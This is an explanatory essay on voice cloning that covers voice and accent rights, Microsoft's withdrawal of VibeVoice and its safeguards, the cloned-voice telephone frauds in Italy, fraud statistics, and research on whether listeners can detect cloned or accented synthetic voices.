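It is hard to see how a right in an accent could work. Millions of people may share one, and nobody could grant permission for all of them. Some would welcome a screen reader that sounds like them, while others would dislike hearing their accent from a machine. If any speaker could object, one refusal could block a project that everyone else wanted. If a government or an association decided, it would also have to rule on who speaks with the accent, including hard cases such as someone who moved to Glasgow at the age of ten.

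A company might still harm people who have an accent by using a synthetic version to mock them or to avoid hiring local narrators. Speakers can at least set conditions before they hand over their recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, does something similar for a language by licensing its speech data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Māori communities. Such terms don't stop a company from collecting other recordings, so they protect a community best when few other recordings of its speech exist.

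### Objections to owning a voice

Giving people a right in their voice could restrict other people's speech. A comedian who clones a politician's voice to make fun of a policy needs it to be recognisable, and the politician would probably block the clip if the law allowed it. Most of the laws and proposals therefore make exceptions. Tennessee's law, the NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft all protect satire and parody. The Japanese panel reasoned that the voice itself is not the product when the audience mainly enjoys newly created humour.

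These exceptions may be less useful in practice than in court. To avoid liability under the NO FAKES bill, platforms would have to remove a clip after a valid complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, has criticised the bill partly because platforms would have good reason to delete lawful parody rather than risk liability. This objection is serious for this takedown system but weaker for a right that someone has to prove in court. A quick way to restore wrongly removed clips would partly answer it.

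A synthetic voice can also resemble a real person's by chance. If one adult in 10,000 sounded enough like it to fool a casual listener, a country with 50 million adults would have 5,000 such people. A developer could not ask them all for consent, and the voice may not have come from any of them, so similarity alone cannot be enough for a claim. Tennessee's requirement of knowledge and Japan's requirement that the audience can tell who the person is both help with this problem. The panel also noted that an accidental resemblance could affect whether the uploader was at fault. For a home project, a record of the training recordings and reference clips can easily show where a voice came from.

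Impressionists have long imitated famous voices without asking. The panel believes they normally infringe nothing, because they use their own voice and people come to hear their skill. They could infringe if the audience took the performance for the real person. Someone who types a script into a cloning program contributes much less of the performance, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently. The distinction is less clear if an impressionist trains a model on their own impression of Tsuda and sells narration in that voice. The impressionist's skill went into the recordings, but customers might buy the narration only because it sounds like Tsuda.

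Ownership of a voice could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because they could sell it. A young actor might sign away the right to their voice in a first contract and later have to compete with a clone that an agency controls. Members of the Japanese panel disagreed about whether people can transfer their publicity rights. The NO FAKES bill would bar living people from selling the right and would limit a licence for an adult's replica to ten years.

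## Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Laws on voices mostly apply after someone has published a clone. The developer of a speech model can act earlier, by choosing which parts of the model to release and which safeguards to build in. Microsoft took down VibeVoice, its voice-cloning model, in September 2025, but other people had already copied it.

### Ten days from release to removal

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 as an open-weight model for long conversations such as podcasts. The user supplied a script and a voice sample for each speaker, and the model could produce up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* describes a test in which 24 people rated VibeVoice above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ElevenLabs V3 for naturalness, realism and expressiveness. Microsoft wrote in documentation that survives as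 *VibeVoice-TTS* that the model could keep a speaker's accent when it switched languages, though not reliably.

A larger version followed on 26 August. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted its weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the project's code from GitHub, a similar site for software. The date of the removal comes from the log of *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup of the project kept by outside developers. The GitHub page came back on 5 September with a short statement but no code.

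The backup's makers had copied the code about two days before the deletion. They could do this because Microsoft had chosen the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute software. The developers of *VibeVoice ComfyUI*, an add-on that runs the model inside another program, cited the same licence when they added the code to their project. By 6 September the backup's log listed unofficial code for fine-tuning, a feature Microsoft had planned but not yet released.

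Microsoft still offered the smaller version's weights on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page about a year after the release, and it added a real-time model in December 2025. The download figures below are from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Version | What Microsoft did | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (built on a 7-billion-parameter language model) | Released it on 26 August 2025 and deleted it on 4 September | Copies on other people's accounts |
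| 1.5B | Removed the code but left the weights | On Microsoft's account, 35,100 downloads |
| Realtime 0.5B | Released it on 3 December 2025 with preset voices only | On Microsoft's account, 649,000 downloads |

One of the copies, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, works with Hugging Face's standard software and comes with instructions for cloning and further training. The large model was therefore at least as easy to use in August 2026 as before Microsoft deleted it.

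### What Microsoft disclosed about the misuse

Microsoft wrote on the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The documentation's installation section now reads "Disabled due to widespread misuse." Microsoft gave no examples in either place. It did not disclose how many cases it had found, how it had found them, or whether anyone was harmed.

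The first phrase could cover many kinds of use. The stated intent was research, and the larger model's card excludes uses such as impersonation without recorded consent and fake recordings of real events, but also background music and any language other than English or Chinese. "Widespread misuse" suggests something more serious than using an unsupported language. Impersonation seems the most likely explanation, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

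Other developers could have learned from the details of the misuse. If most of it was celebrity voices in joke videos, a watermark might help platforms label the videos. It would be much less useful to someone who receives a fraudulent phone call, since few people can run a detector during a conversation.

Microsoft also dropped its stated condition for restoring the project. In an earlier version of *VibeVoice* (2025), which another developer copied in December, the company said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The current version mentions only that Microsoft removed the code. Microsoft probably could not have met the original condition, because it had no control over existing copies of the project.

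### Licence terms

A licence can forbid impersonation, but VibeVoice's MIT licence does not. The model card ruled out cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", even for satire, which many voice laws protect. A court might have to decide whether the card's restrictions bind someone who received the model under the MIT licence.

Enforcing clearer terms would still require finding whoever broke them. Such terms probably influence companies and universities, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, and the Glasgow history society would presumably follow them too. But someone willing to commit fraud has little reason to worry about a software licence.

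Some restrictions also serve a commercial purpose. The French company Mistral released its speech model Voxtral TTS in March 2026 under a licence that forbids commercial use. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* card attributes this restriction to the licence on the model's reference voices. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use, and that businesses can pay Mistral $0.016 per 1,000 characters to use the new model on its servers.

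### Withheld encoders and fixed voices

Mistral also left out the encoder, the network that turns a recording into numbers the rest of the model can use. A model needs one to clone a voice from a clip. According to *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the reference clip can last from 3 to 30 seconds. The encoder turns every 80 milliseconds of it into 37 codes, one with 8,192 possible values and 36 with 21 each. A ten-second clip becomes 4,625 codes, which hold about ten times as much information per second as the codes in XTTS.

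The public release does not include the encoder's weights, so supplying a reference clip produces an error. *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide by the developers of the model-running program vLLM, lists this error as a known limitation. Users can instead choose from the 20 preset voices on the model card. Customers who want another voice have to use Mistral's own platform.

Microsoft took the same approach with its real-time model. In the model card, *VibeVoice*, the company explains that it removed the acoustic tokenizer, which contains the encoder, so that users could not add voices themselves. It supplied the preset voices as precomputed numbers and invited anyone who needed another voice to contact the team. In December it added voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English.

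This safeguard is stronger than the others because it does not depend on the user's cooperation, since the user cannot switch on a part that is not on the computer. A skilled and determined group could still clone voices with such a model, but most people who download one could not. The safeguard had less effect in Microsoft's case because the 1.5B model, which can clone voices, was still on the company's account.

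Preset voices protect people from impersonation only if their own voices are not among them. They do not prevent deception that needs no particular voice, such as a call from an invented bank employee. The people whose voices are used also need to have agreed to this use.

Withholding the encoder hinders accent projects in particular, because fine-tuning a model of this kind also requires the encoder to turn the training recordings into codes. The Glasgow volunteer could not train Voxtral's public release on recordings of twelve speakers, even though all of them consented. Asking Microsoft for a custom voice might work for one history society, but the company would need many staff to check such requests from everyone with a neglected accent.

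### Watermarks and spoken disclaimers

An audio watermark is a pattern of small changes to the sound, mostly where louder sounds hide them from listeners. A matching detector checks for the pattern. A good watermark survives ordinary handling such as compression, so a platform can recognise a clip that has been saved and reposted. Developers who do business in the EU now also have a legal reason to add one.

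The voice-cloning company Resemble AI adds its PerTh watermark by default to speech from Chatterbox, the open-weight model that the Singapore researchers fine-tuned. The watermark's detector is public, and the company reports nearly perfect detection after MP3 compression and common edits. The Glasgow society's guide would carry the watermark without any extra work, and a local radio station that received part of the guide could use the detector to check whether the narrator was synthetic.

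Microsoft described VibeVoice as automatically adding a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI," to each audio file. Listeners do not need a detector to recognize it, so it is useful to someone who has only a telephone. However, it is a nuisance for legitimate users, who may not want it repeated in every section of an audio guide when one notice at the start would do.

A user who controls the software can leave out a watermark or a disclaimer, so both work best with people who don't intend to deceive. A missing watermark is also no evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 synthetic clips, 600 of them watermarked, and its detector finds 99.7% of watermarks. It will identify about 598 clips and miss all 400 that have no watermark. Only a better general detector of synthetic speech could help identify those 400.

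Microsoft's model card for the larger version mentions another measure, which is to log requests in scrambled form and look for patterns of abuse. The maintainers of *vibevoice-models*, another set of copies, describe all three measures as "baked into the released weights". That cannot be true of the logging. A company can log requests to a demonstration on its own servers, but the weights are a file of numbers, and running a downloaded copy at home sends no record to anyone.

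### Hosted services can check, but often haven't

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can ask for proof of consent before cloning a voice, keep a record of what each customer generates, and close accounts. It can also fix a weakness for every customer at once.

Microsoft also sells voice cloning as a hosted service. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* reports that users must agree to obtain the speaker's explicit consent, disclose that the speech is synthetic and avoid impersonation. Microsoft also watermarks the output and reports a detection rate of 99.7% across various kinds of editing. Users receive only the finished audio, so they cannot simply choose a version without the watermark.

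Many services have made little use of their control. In March 2025 the US non-profit Consumer Reports examined voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers were able to clone a voice from public audio on ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Those four companies relied on customers to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks, but the researchers did not consider either foolproof. Four of the six companies asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. Closing such an account achieves little if its owner can open another in minutes.

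Some newer services do more to check consent. Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS, which appeared in September 2026, clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio only after a consent check, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). PatientDesk AI uses a read-aloud check for professional clones. It is unclear how common such checks have become, because nobody seems to have repeated the Consumer Reports test on the same six products.

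A consent check can show that the owner of a voice took part, but not that they understood the contract. Gayanne Potter recorded her voice for ReadSpeaker herself, so a check would not have prevented her dispute with the company.

### The argument over open release

Most of the speech synthesis available to people with neglected accents comes from openly released models. The Johns Hopkins and *Accent Vector* experiments both started from XTTS-v2's public weights. A company with a hosted service can decide not to support a Glasgow accent because it has too few paying customers there, but a volunteer with open weights can add the accent with only speakers, a graphics card and time. Researchers who test detectors of synthetic speech also need models they can run thousands of times under controlled conditions.

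Privacy is another good reason to run a model at home. The Glasgow narrator's recordings can stay on one computer, and the society can delete them and the adapter without trusting a company's deletion policy. Someone losing their speech to illness may prefer not to upload recordings of family conversations. A local copy also keeps working if the company raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

But the people who bear the risk of an open release are often not the people who benefit. A woman whose voice a stranger clones gets nothing from the accent research and had no say in the release. If the stranger used a hosted service, she can ask the company to remove the clone and identify the customer, but the developer of a downloaded model probably cannot do either. The developer also cannot recall the model, and copies of VibeVoice spread within ten days.

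Microsoft had been more cautious with an earlier model, VALL-E 2. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) classed it as a hazard, noting that the company had not released it to the public and that there was no documented harm. Keeping a model private prevents copies from circulating, but it also means that a volunteer in Glasgow cannot fine-tune it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm one more release adds. Impostors already had alternatives when VibeVoice appeared. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a speaker similarity of 0.689 for the 1.5B version on an English test, below the 0.713 of MaskGCT, a 2024 model. The comparison leaves out the larger version, which may have been better. VibeVoice's advantage was that it could generate 90 minutes of conversation, which would help someone fake a podcast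 but is unnecessary for a short message.

More alternatives have appeared since the withdrawal. Qwen3-TTS, which came out four months later, scores 0.714 in the same comparison. Like VoxCPM2, it can be fine-tuned on a home computer such as the Glasgow volunteer's.

Withdrawing VibeVoice therefore probably did not prevent much determined misuse. It may have deterred casual users, who would have found a notice instead of installation instructions, but Microsoft published no figures that would show whether it did. The withdrawal did little to hinder either honest users or impostors, for the same reason.

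The same reasoning is less convincing as a defence of every new release. If each developer points to the models that others have already published, no developer has a reason to hold back, even though each release can be cheaper, more realistic or easier to use than the last. Withholding a model has more effect when it can do something that no open model can yet do, and it has to happen before the weights are public.

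The real-time model suggests that developers can leave out cloning and still attract users. In July 2026 it had about 18 times as many downloads as the 1.5B model, although it is also smaller and faster, and automated systems can inflate download counts. Many people who want an accent do not need a particular person's voice. A developer could pay a few Glaswegians to record preset voices and publish those without an encoder, which would be enough for most audio guides and screen readers. Preset voices would not help someone who wants a synthetic version of their own voice, and the developer would still decide which accents to include.

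## A cloned minister's voice on the telephone

Microsoft never explained how people had misused VibeVoice, but police and newspapers have described several telephone frauds in detail. In the best-known case, in early February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest business people for money. The evidence that they cloned his voice with AI is weaker than news reports around the world suggested.

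The first caller usually posed as Giovanni Montalbano, an invented ministry official, according to la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong* (2025). Montalbano asked to arrange an urgent conversation between the head of the company and the minister. The false Crosetto then described a fictitious kidnapping of Italian journalists in the Middle East. He said the state needed private money to free them quickly and that the Bank of Italy would repay it within days.

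The callers tried to reach Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, Marco Tronchetti Provera of Pirelli, and the families behind Menarini, Beretta, Esselunga and EssilorLuxottica, among others. In most of the known cases, secretaries refused to put the fake minister through.

Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is the only person known to have paid. Corriere della Sera's *Entrepreneurs defrauded under the name of Crosetto* (2025) puts the total at just over €900,000, in two transfers to a Dutch account. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* gives a slightly higher figure, with each transfer just over €470,000. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the callers allegedly asked him for another million and that prosecutors were investigating two Dutch nationals.

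Milan prosecutors had frozen nearly a million euros of Moratti's money in the Netherlands by 12 February, according to LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025). They later returned almost all of it to him.

### Was it a clone?

Early reports from the news agency ANSA differ on how certain the cloning was. On 9 February, *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) said the callers had "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice. A day later, *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025) stated this as fact, as did StratNews Global when it reported that the police had frozen the money.

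Reporters closer to the investigation were less sure. La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025) reported that the callers "may have used software to disguise their voices" and that investigators were doing little to pursue the possibility of AI. Neither la Repubblica nor Corriere mentions a recording of the false minister or a forensic test. Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025) reported that investigators questioned everyone who had spoken directly to the false minister, general or staff. But witnesses can't tell from their memory of a stressful call whether they heard a clone or a good impressionist.

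A clone is still quite likely, since Crosetto often speaks in public and voice-cloning tools were cheap and easy to use by 2025. But no court seems to have decided how the callers produced the voice.

### What the voice contributed

Much of the deception would have worked with any confident speaker. The request seemed to come from a minister, and investigators thought victims might have believed they were carrying out an official order. The callers said the matter was urgent and concerned national security, which gave victims reasons to act at once and tell no one. The promised refund made a large payment seem less risky. On some calls, software made the minister's real number appear on the victim's phone.

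The voice mattered only at the last stage, once a secretary had put the call through. Most targets had probably heard Crosetto mainly on television, so the imitation may not have needed to be very good. Moratti told an Italian newspaper that everything had seemed authentic, according to nss magazine. Tronchetti Provera reportedly also spoke to the false Crosetto, but didn't pay. Two known outcomes are too few to show how much the voice helped.

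A fraud at the Italian private bank Fideuram a year later is better evidence of what a cloned voice can add, because the victim knew the person whose voice he heard. In *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), il Giornale reports that the bank's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company, asking for urgent transfers for a deal abroad. Molesini then got a call from someone whose voice he recognised as that of Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer he knew. Nastasi knew nothing about the fraud, but emails that appeared to come from his firm supplied the account details, and about €95 million left the bank.

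According to the newspaper, the cloned voice sets this case apart from earlier frauds, including the Moratti case. But the voice was one of three channels that seemed to confirm each other, and Molesini might have hesitated if he had received only the call. The next day, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported similar frauds at two more banks, with losses of €24 million and €2 million.

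Anyone can recognise this kind of call without judging the voice. The caller claims to be someone powerful or familiar, unexpectedly asks for money, gives reasons to hurry and keep quiet, and wants the money sent to an account the listener has never used.

### Official figures

The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the main totals, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks down the losses linked to AI. The figure for government impersonation comes from a brochure by IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints.

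| Type of crime reported in the US in 2025 | Losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20,877 million |
| All complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| Investment fraud with AI | $632 million |
| Business email fraud with AI | Over $30 million |
| Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice | Over $5 million |
| Government impersonation, with or without AI | $797.9 million |

About 71% of the $893 million that headlines often cite for AI fraud is investment fraud, where AI may have written the messages or made a video of a celebrity. The closest figure for voice cloning is the $5 million lost to distress calls, less than 1% of the AI total, but this excludes cloned voices in other kinds of fraud. A case like Fideuram, which alone cost many times as much as all the distress calls, would probably count as business fraud.

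Europol, the EU's police agency, has no comparable number. The fraud chapter of its *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes criminals using AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, but doesn't count voice-cloning cases or losses. The closest figure comes from its *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing*, which estimates that fraud with faked caller numbers costs €850 million a year worldwide. This measures a different part of the deception, since a caller can fake the ministry's number and speak in their own voice. The estimate is also rough, and *Call Traceback and Number Identification* (Kaehl, May 2026), a Europol presentation, put the losses only at "hundreds of millions".

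These totals are uncertain partly because few victims record their calls, so most people who file a complaint have to guess from memory whether AI produced the voice. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims don't report the crime or don't realise that it involved AI. This is probably right for AI fraud as a whole, but voice-cloning losses could also be overcounted, because a victim who has read about clones may blame one for a call from a human impressionist. If Moratti had filed an American complaint, his loss might well have gone into the AI total even though investigators had not established that the callers used AI.

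Attempts to correct for unreported crime don't solve this. The Consumer Federation of America puts US losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting in general, rather than a separate measurement of AI fraud.

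A loss total also depends on whether it includes money that victims get back. Fideuram's loss was €95 million on the day of the transfers and at least €36 million after banks and prosecutors had traced the rest.

### What accent fine-tuning adds

A caller imitating Crosetto would have had little need to fine-tune a model. Criminals can buy voice-cloning tools that need only seconds of genuine audio, according to an INTERPOL report described in The European's *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime*. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime* reports that Europol had already said in 2025 that such tools were easy to get and required little technical skill. Fine-tuning on a politician's speeches might improve the imitation, but a rushed telephone call may not require that.

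The risk is greater for people whose accents zero-shot cloning tends to lose, such as Scottish speakers. If a stranger cloned a Glasgow woman's voice from a social media video and rang her son, the wrong vowels might make him suspicious. A published adapter for the Glasgow accent could remove that clue. The people who would lose this accidental protection would also benefit from a screen reader or an audio guide in their own accent.

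An impostor may not need the adapter, though, because a local accomplice can supply the accent and use voice conversion to change the timbre. This would fit la Repubblica's remark about software to disguise voices and its report that at least two of the callers spoke "perfect Italian".

An accent model could also help a caller who isn't imitating a specific person. Giovanni Montalbano did not exist, so the caller using that name needed only a voice that people would accept as an Italian official's. Human callers can do this well. The European Commission's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network* (July 2026) describes a group that ran telephone fraud from several call centres in Albania and caused losses of at least €50 million. But such groups have to recruit and pay people who speak the victims' language. Europol reports that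 criminals increasingly use automated voice bots to find promising victims before a human takes over. A fine-tuned model could let the bots speak with a local accent at little cost per call.

Fine-tuning for a widely spoken accent adds little to what preset voices, such as Kokoro's British one, already offer. An impostor also doesn't need a local accent for many roles. People are used to bank employees from other regions, for example. The accent would matter more for a caller who claims to be from the neighbourhood, such as a parish volunteer or a local police officer. It is unknown how many more people would believe such a caller because of the accent.

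No documented fraud seems to have used a locally fine-tuned speech model. The reports on the Crosetto and Fideuram calls name no model. Europol describes criminals who adapt AI models with their own material, but its examples are language models adapted with malware and fraud instructions. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because the police would normally have to seize the caller's computer to find out. It does suggest that the known frauds did not require fine-tuning.

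For the Glasgow society, an adapter trained only on the narrator therefore mainly puts the narrator at risk, while one trained on ten speakers is more useful for giving the accent to a stolen or invented voice.

### Defences for the person called

The best-supported defence is to hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number from an earlier contact or an official website. Crosetto, quoted in nss magazine, says the fraud came to light when a friend rang him directly. By the time Moratti spoke to the real minister, who told him to go to the police, he had already agreed to the transfers. One call to Nastasi's office would probably have exposed the Fideuram fraud. This evidence comes from individual cases rather than a trial of the method, but the check works because cloning someone's voice doesn't let a fraudster answer that person's phone.

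Calling back is a useful check only if the number comes from someone other than the caller. "Montalbano" asked EssilorLuxottica's management to ring back on a number in Belgium, where the minister was supposedly attending a NATO meeting. Europol warns of similar "callback scams". The number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling either, although telephone companies can make it more reliable. Finnish operators block calls from abroad that display a Finnish number unless they can verify the number. This wouldn't stop someone who calls from a genuine foreign number, as the gang impersonating Crosetto sometimes did.

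People can refuse some requests without checking who is calling. When callers posing as Europol officers took more than €2.5 million from people in Bavaria, a Europol spokesperson said the agency's officers had no legal power to ask people for money, according to IamExpat's *Warnings issued after Europol phone scam cons Germans out of millions*.

A family code word is useful when a relative seems to be ringing from a borrowed phone and there is no known number to try. The family agrees on the word in person and keeps it out of messages and social media. If the caller doesn't know it, the listener should assume the call is a fraud and contact the relative or another family member. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. People may forget the word, or excuse a crying "daughter" for forgetting it, so it is best to practise occasionally. A family code word would not have helped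 Moratti, whose caller posed as a minister, but a company could use a code word for large payments.

Delaying payments helps when the fraudster has already convinced the victim. Moratti reportedly used an instant transfer, and prosecutors recovered the money only because it was still in the Dutch account. In the Fideuram case, a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors seized another €13 million in Portugal. The missing €36 million had already been converted into cryptocurrency. A hold of a day or two on a first large payment to a new account would have given both victims time to talk to somebody. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud.

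A delay is less useful if the caller keeps talking to the victim during it, so someone at the bank should also ring and ask about the payment. The FBI does something similar for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the bureau has warned more than 8,000 of them and, by its own estimate, reduced losses by more than $500 million. This type of fraud is slower, but the FBI's experience suggests that people will listen to a warning while they are still paying. Holds also delay honest payments, such as a deposit on a house, which is a reason to limit them to unusual transfers.

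Banks and other companies should also stop accepting a voice as a password. Voice-recognition systems typically compare a caller's speaker embedding with a stored one, so better cloning tends to defeat them directly. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at a British bank with a synthetic copy of his voice.

Recorded consent can also be faked. Italy's Polizia di Stato investigated a group that used deception to sign more than a thousand people up for energy contracts. Where a supplier required a voice recording, the group altered the victim's recorded speech with audio editors or AI apps. A company can instead require customers to confirm in an app or by letter before the contract starts.

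## Can listeners and software spot an accented clone?

Hanging up and calling back works no matter how good the clone is. People who get a suspicious call also listen for something odd in the voice, and some companies use software meant to detect synthetic speech. A son who hears his mother ask for money may wonder whether the voice sounds like her, or whether it sounds human. Researchers usually test these two questions separately, and the results differ.

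### Does it sound like this person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used ElevenLabs to clone 220 American speakers from two recordings each. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic. In *VIPBench* (2026), Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners a similar question, using clones of 100 American public figures from a newer commercial model, Cartesia Sonic 3.

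| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners also had more trouble with real voices, so the lower figures for Sonic 3 do not mean that it makes worse clones. Tang and Groh used clips from different interviews and podcasts, while Barrington and colleagues' speakers made all their recordings for one project. When Tang and Groh took two clips from the same recording, 91% of answers were "same person". It is fairer to compare the clone with a second real recording within each experiment, where it scored 17 and 10 points lower.

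Software that compares voices may be easier to fool than human listeners. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models that can score how similar two voices are. At high scores, listeners accepted synthetic voices as the same speaker less often than they accepted real voices with the same score. A bank's voice login might therefore accept a clone that a human employee would think was someone else.

### Does it sound human?

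Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners whether single clips were real or synthetic. The listeners correctly judged 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found even less difference between clones and people. They took 40 speakers from VCTK, the collection that also supplied the British accent vector, and cloned each with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech. Fifty British listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. A second experiment, with 50 new listeners, added 40 synthetic voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners called only 39% of those human, so they could recognise some synthetic speech.

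The table gives the share of clips that listeners called human.

| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed test | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues, same clones as Lavan | 172 | 56% | 49% |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

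A listener who calls every voice human will be right about all the real ones, even if they can't tell real voices from clones. Researchers therefore also calculate d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often listeners call real voices human with how often they call clones human. A d′ of 0 means a listener can't tell the two apart, and an unbiased listener with a d′ of 1 would be right 69% of the time. Lavan and colleagues found average d′ values of 0.10 and 0.13 for clones.

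In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same clips and found a d′ of 0.20. Their listeners were right 54% of the time. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones, with average ratings of 3.74 and 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The recordings may explain the difference from the Barrington result. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and removed breaths and background noise from all their clips. In the Barrington test, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, with audible noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions. This would probably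 help less against voice conversion, because the hesitations would come from a real person.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested newer models in an online game that collected 35,532 answers. Players recognised 71.2% of the synthetic clips overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services and 65.9% of those from models that, like XTTS, predict audio codes one after another. Older systems in the game raised the overall figure.

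Müller and Choong also compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on synthetic clips had hardly changed, but accuracy on real ones had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but the new game probably also used different real recordings, some of which may have sounded worse. Either way, players called more than a third of the real voices fake, so a person relying on hearing alone could easily hang up on a real relative.

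### Human, but not her

In the Barrington experiments, the median listener accepted a clone as the voice of the person it copied 83% of the time, while a second group called only 39% of clones human. The groups had different tasks, and only the second knew that AI was involved, so the gap is not a precise measurement. But listeners can evidently recognise the speaker in a clone that still sounds synthetic.

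A clone can also sound human without sounding like the person it copies. Listeners judged Lavan and colleagues' clones to be human almost as often as real voices, but in 41% of the answers in Tang and Groh's study, listeners judged a clone and its speaker to be different people. If a clone of a Glasgow woman had American vowels, it might sound human to her son, but not like her.

In the Mandarin experiment by Yang and colleagues, clones of people with heavy accents were easier to understand than the original speakers but lost some likeness to them. The loss of likeness was clear for two of the three services, AnyVoice and MiniMax, but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones scored lower for likeness overall. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own region, who were the most likely to notice a weakened accent and might have heard a larger difference.

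### Listeners who know the accent

Fine-tuning could restore the missing accent, which might make people from the region more trusting. For *Eh?*, Kirk (2025) recorded men speaking Scottish Standard English and Dundonian, the dialect of Dundee, and used AI to give each recording a new voice. He then asked 100 mostly Scottish listeners and 100 people from southern and eastern England which recordings were human.

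The Scottish listeners were somewhat better at telling human voices from AI ones. They correctly identified 57% of genuine voices, compared with 52% for the English listeners, according to Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects*. But according to the abstract of *Eh?*, the Scottish listeners were no better at telling the difference in Dundonian than in standard speech. They also tended to answer "human", mainly when they heard Dundonian. The English listeners did so more evenly across Dundonian and standard speech.

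Kirk argues that Scottish people assume a Dundonian voice belongs to a person because they rarely hear technology speak as they do. Other interviews support this. Seven of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed said they had never heard an AI voice with their accent. In an American experiment described by the University of Florida (2024), a listener asked to pick out synthetic clips could not recall any computer voice with a "proper English accent".

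If expectations cause the bias, changing them should reduce it. In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, Kirk (2026) told Scottish listeners that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects, and they answered "human" less often. A general warning about AI scams had no measurable effect by itself. However, Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that the messages made listeners more cautious but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. Listeners will therefore also be more suspicious of some real Scottish callers.

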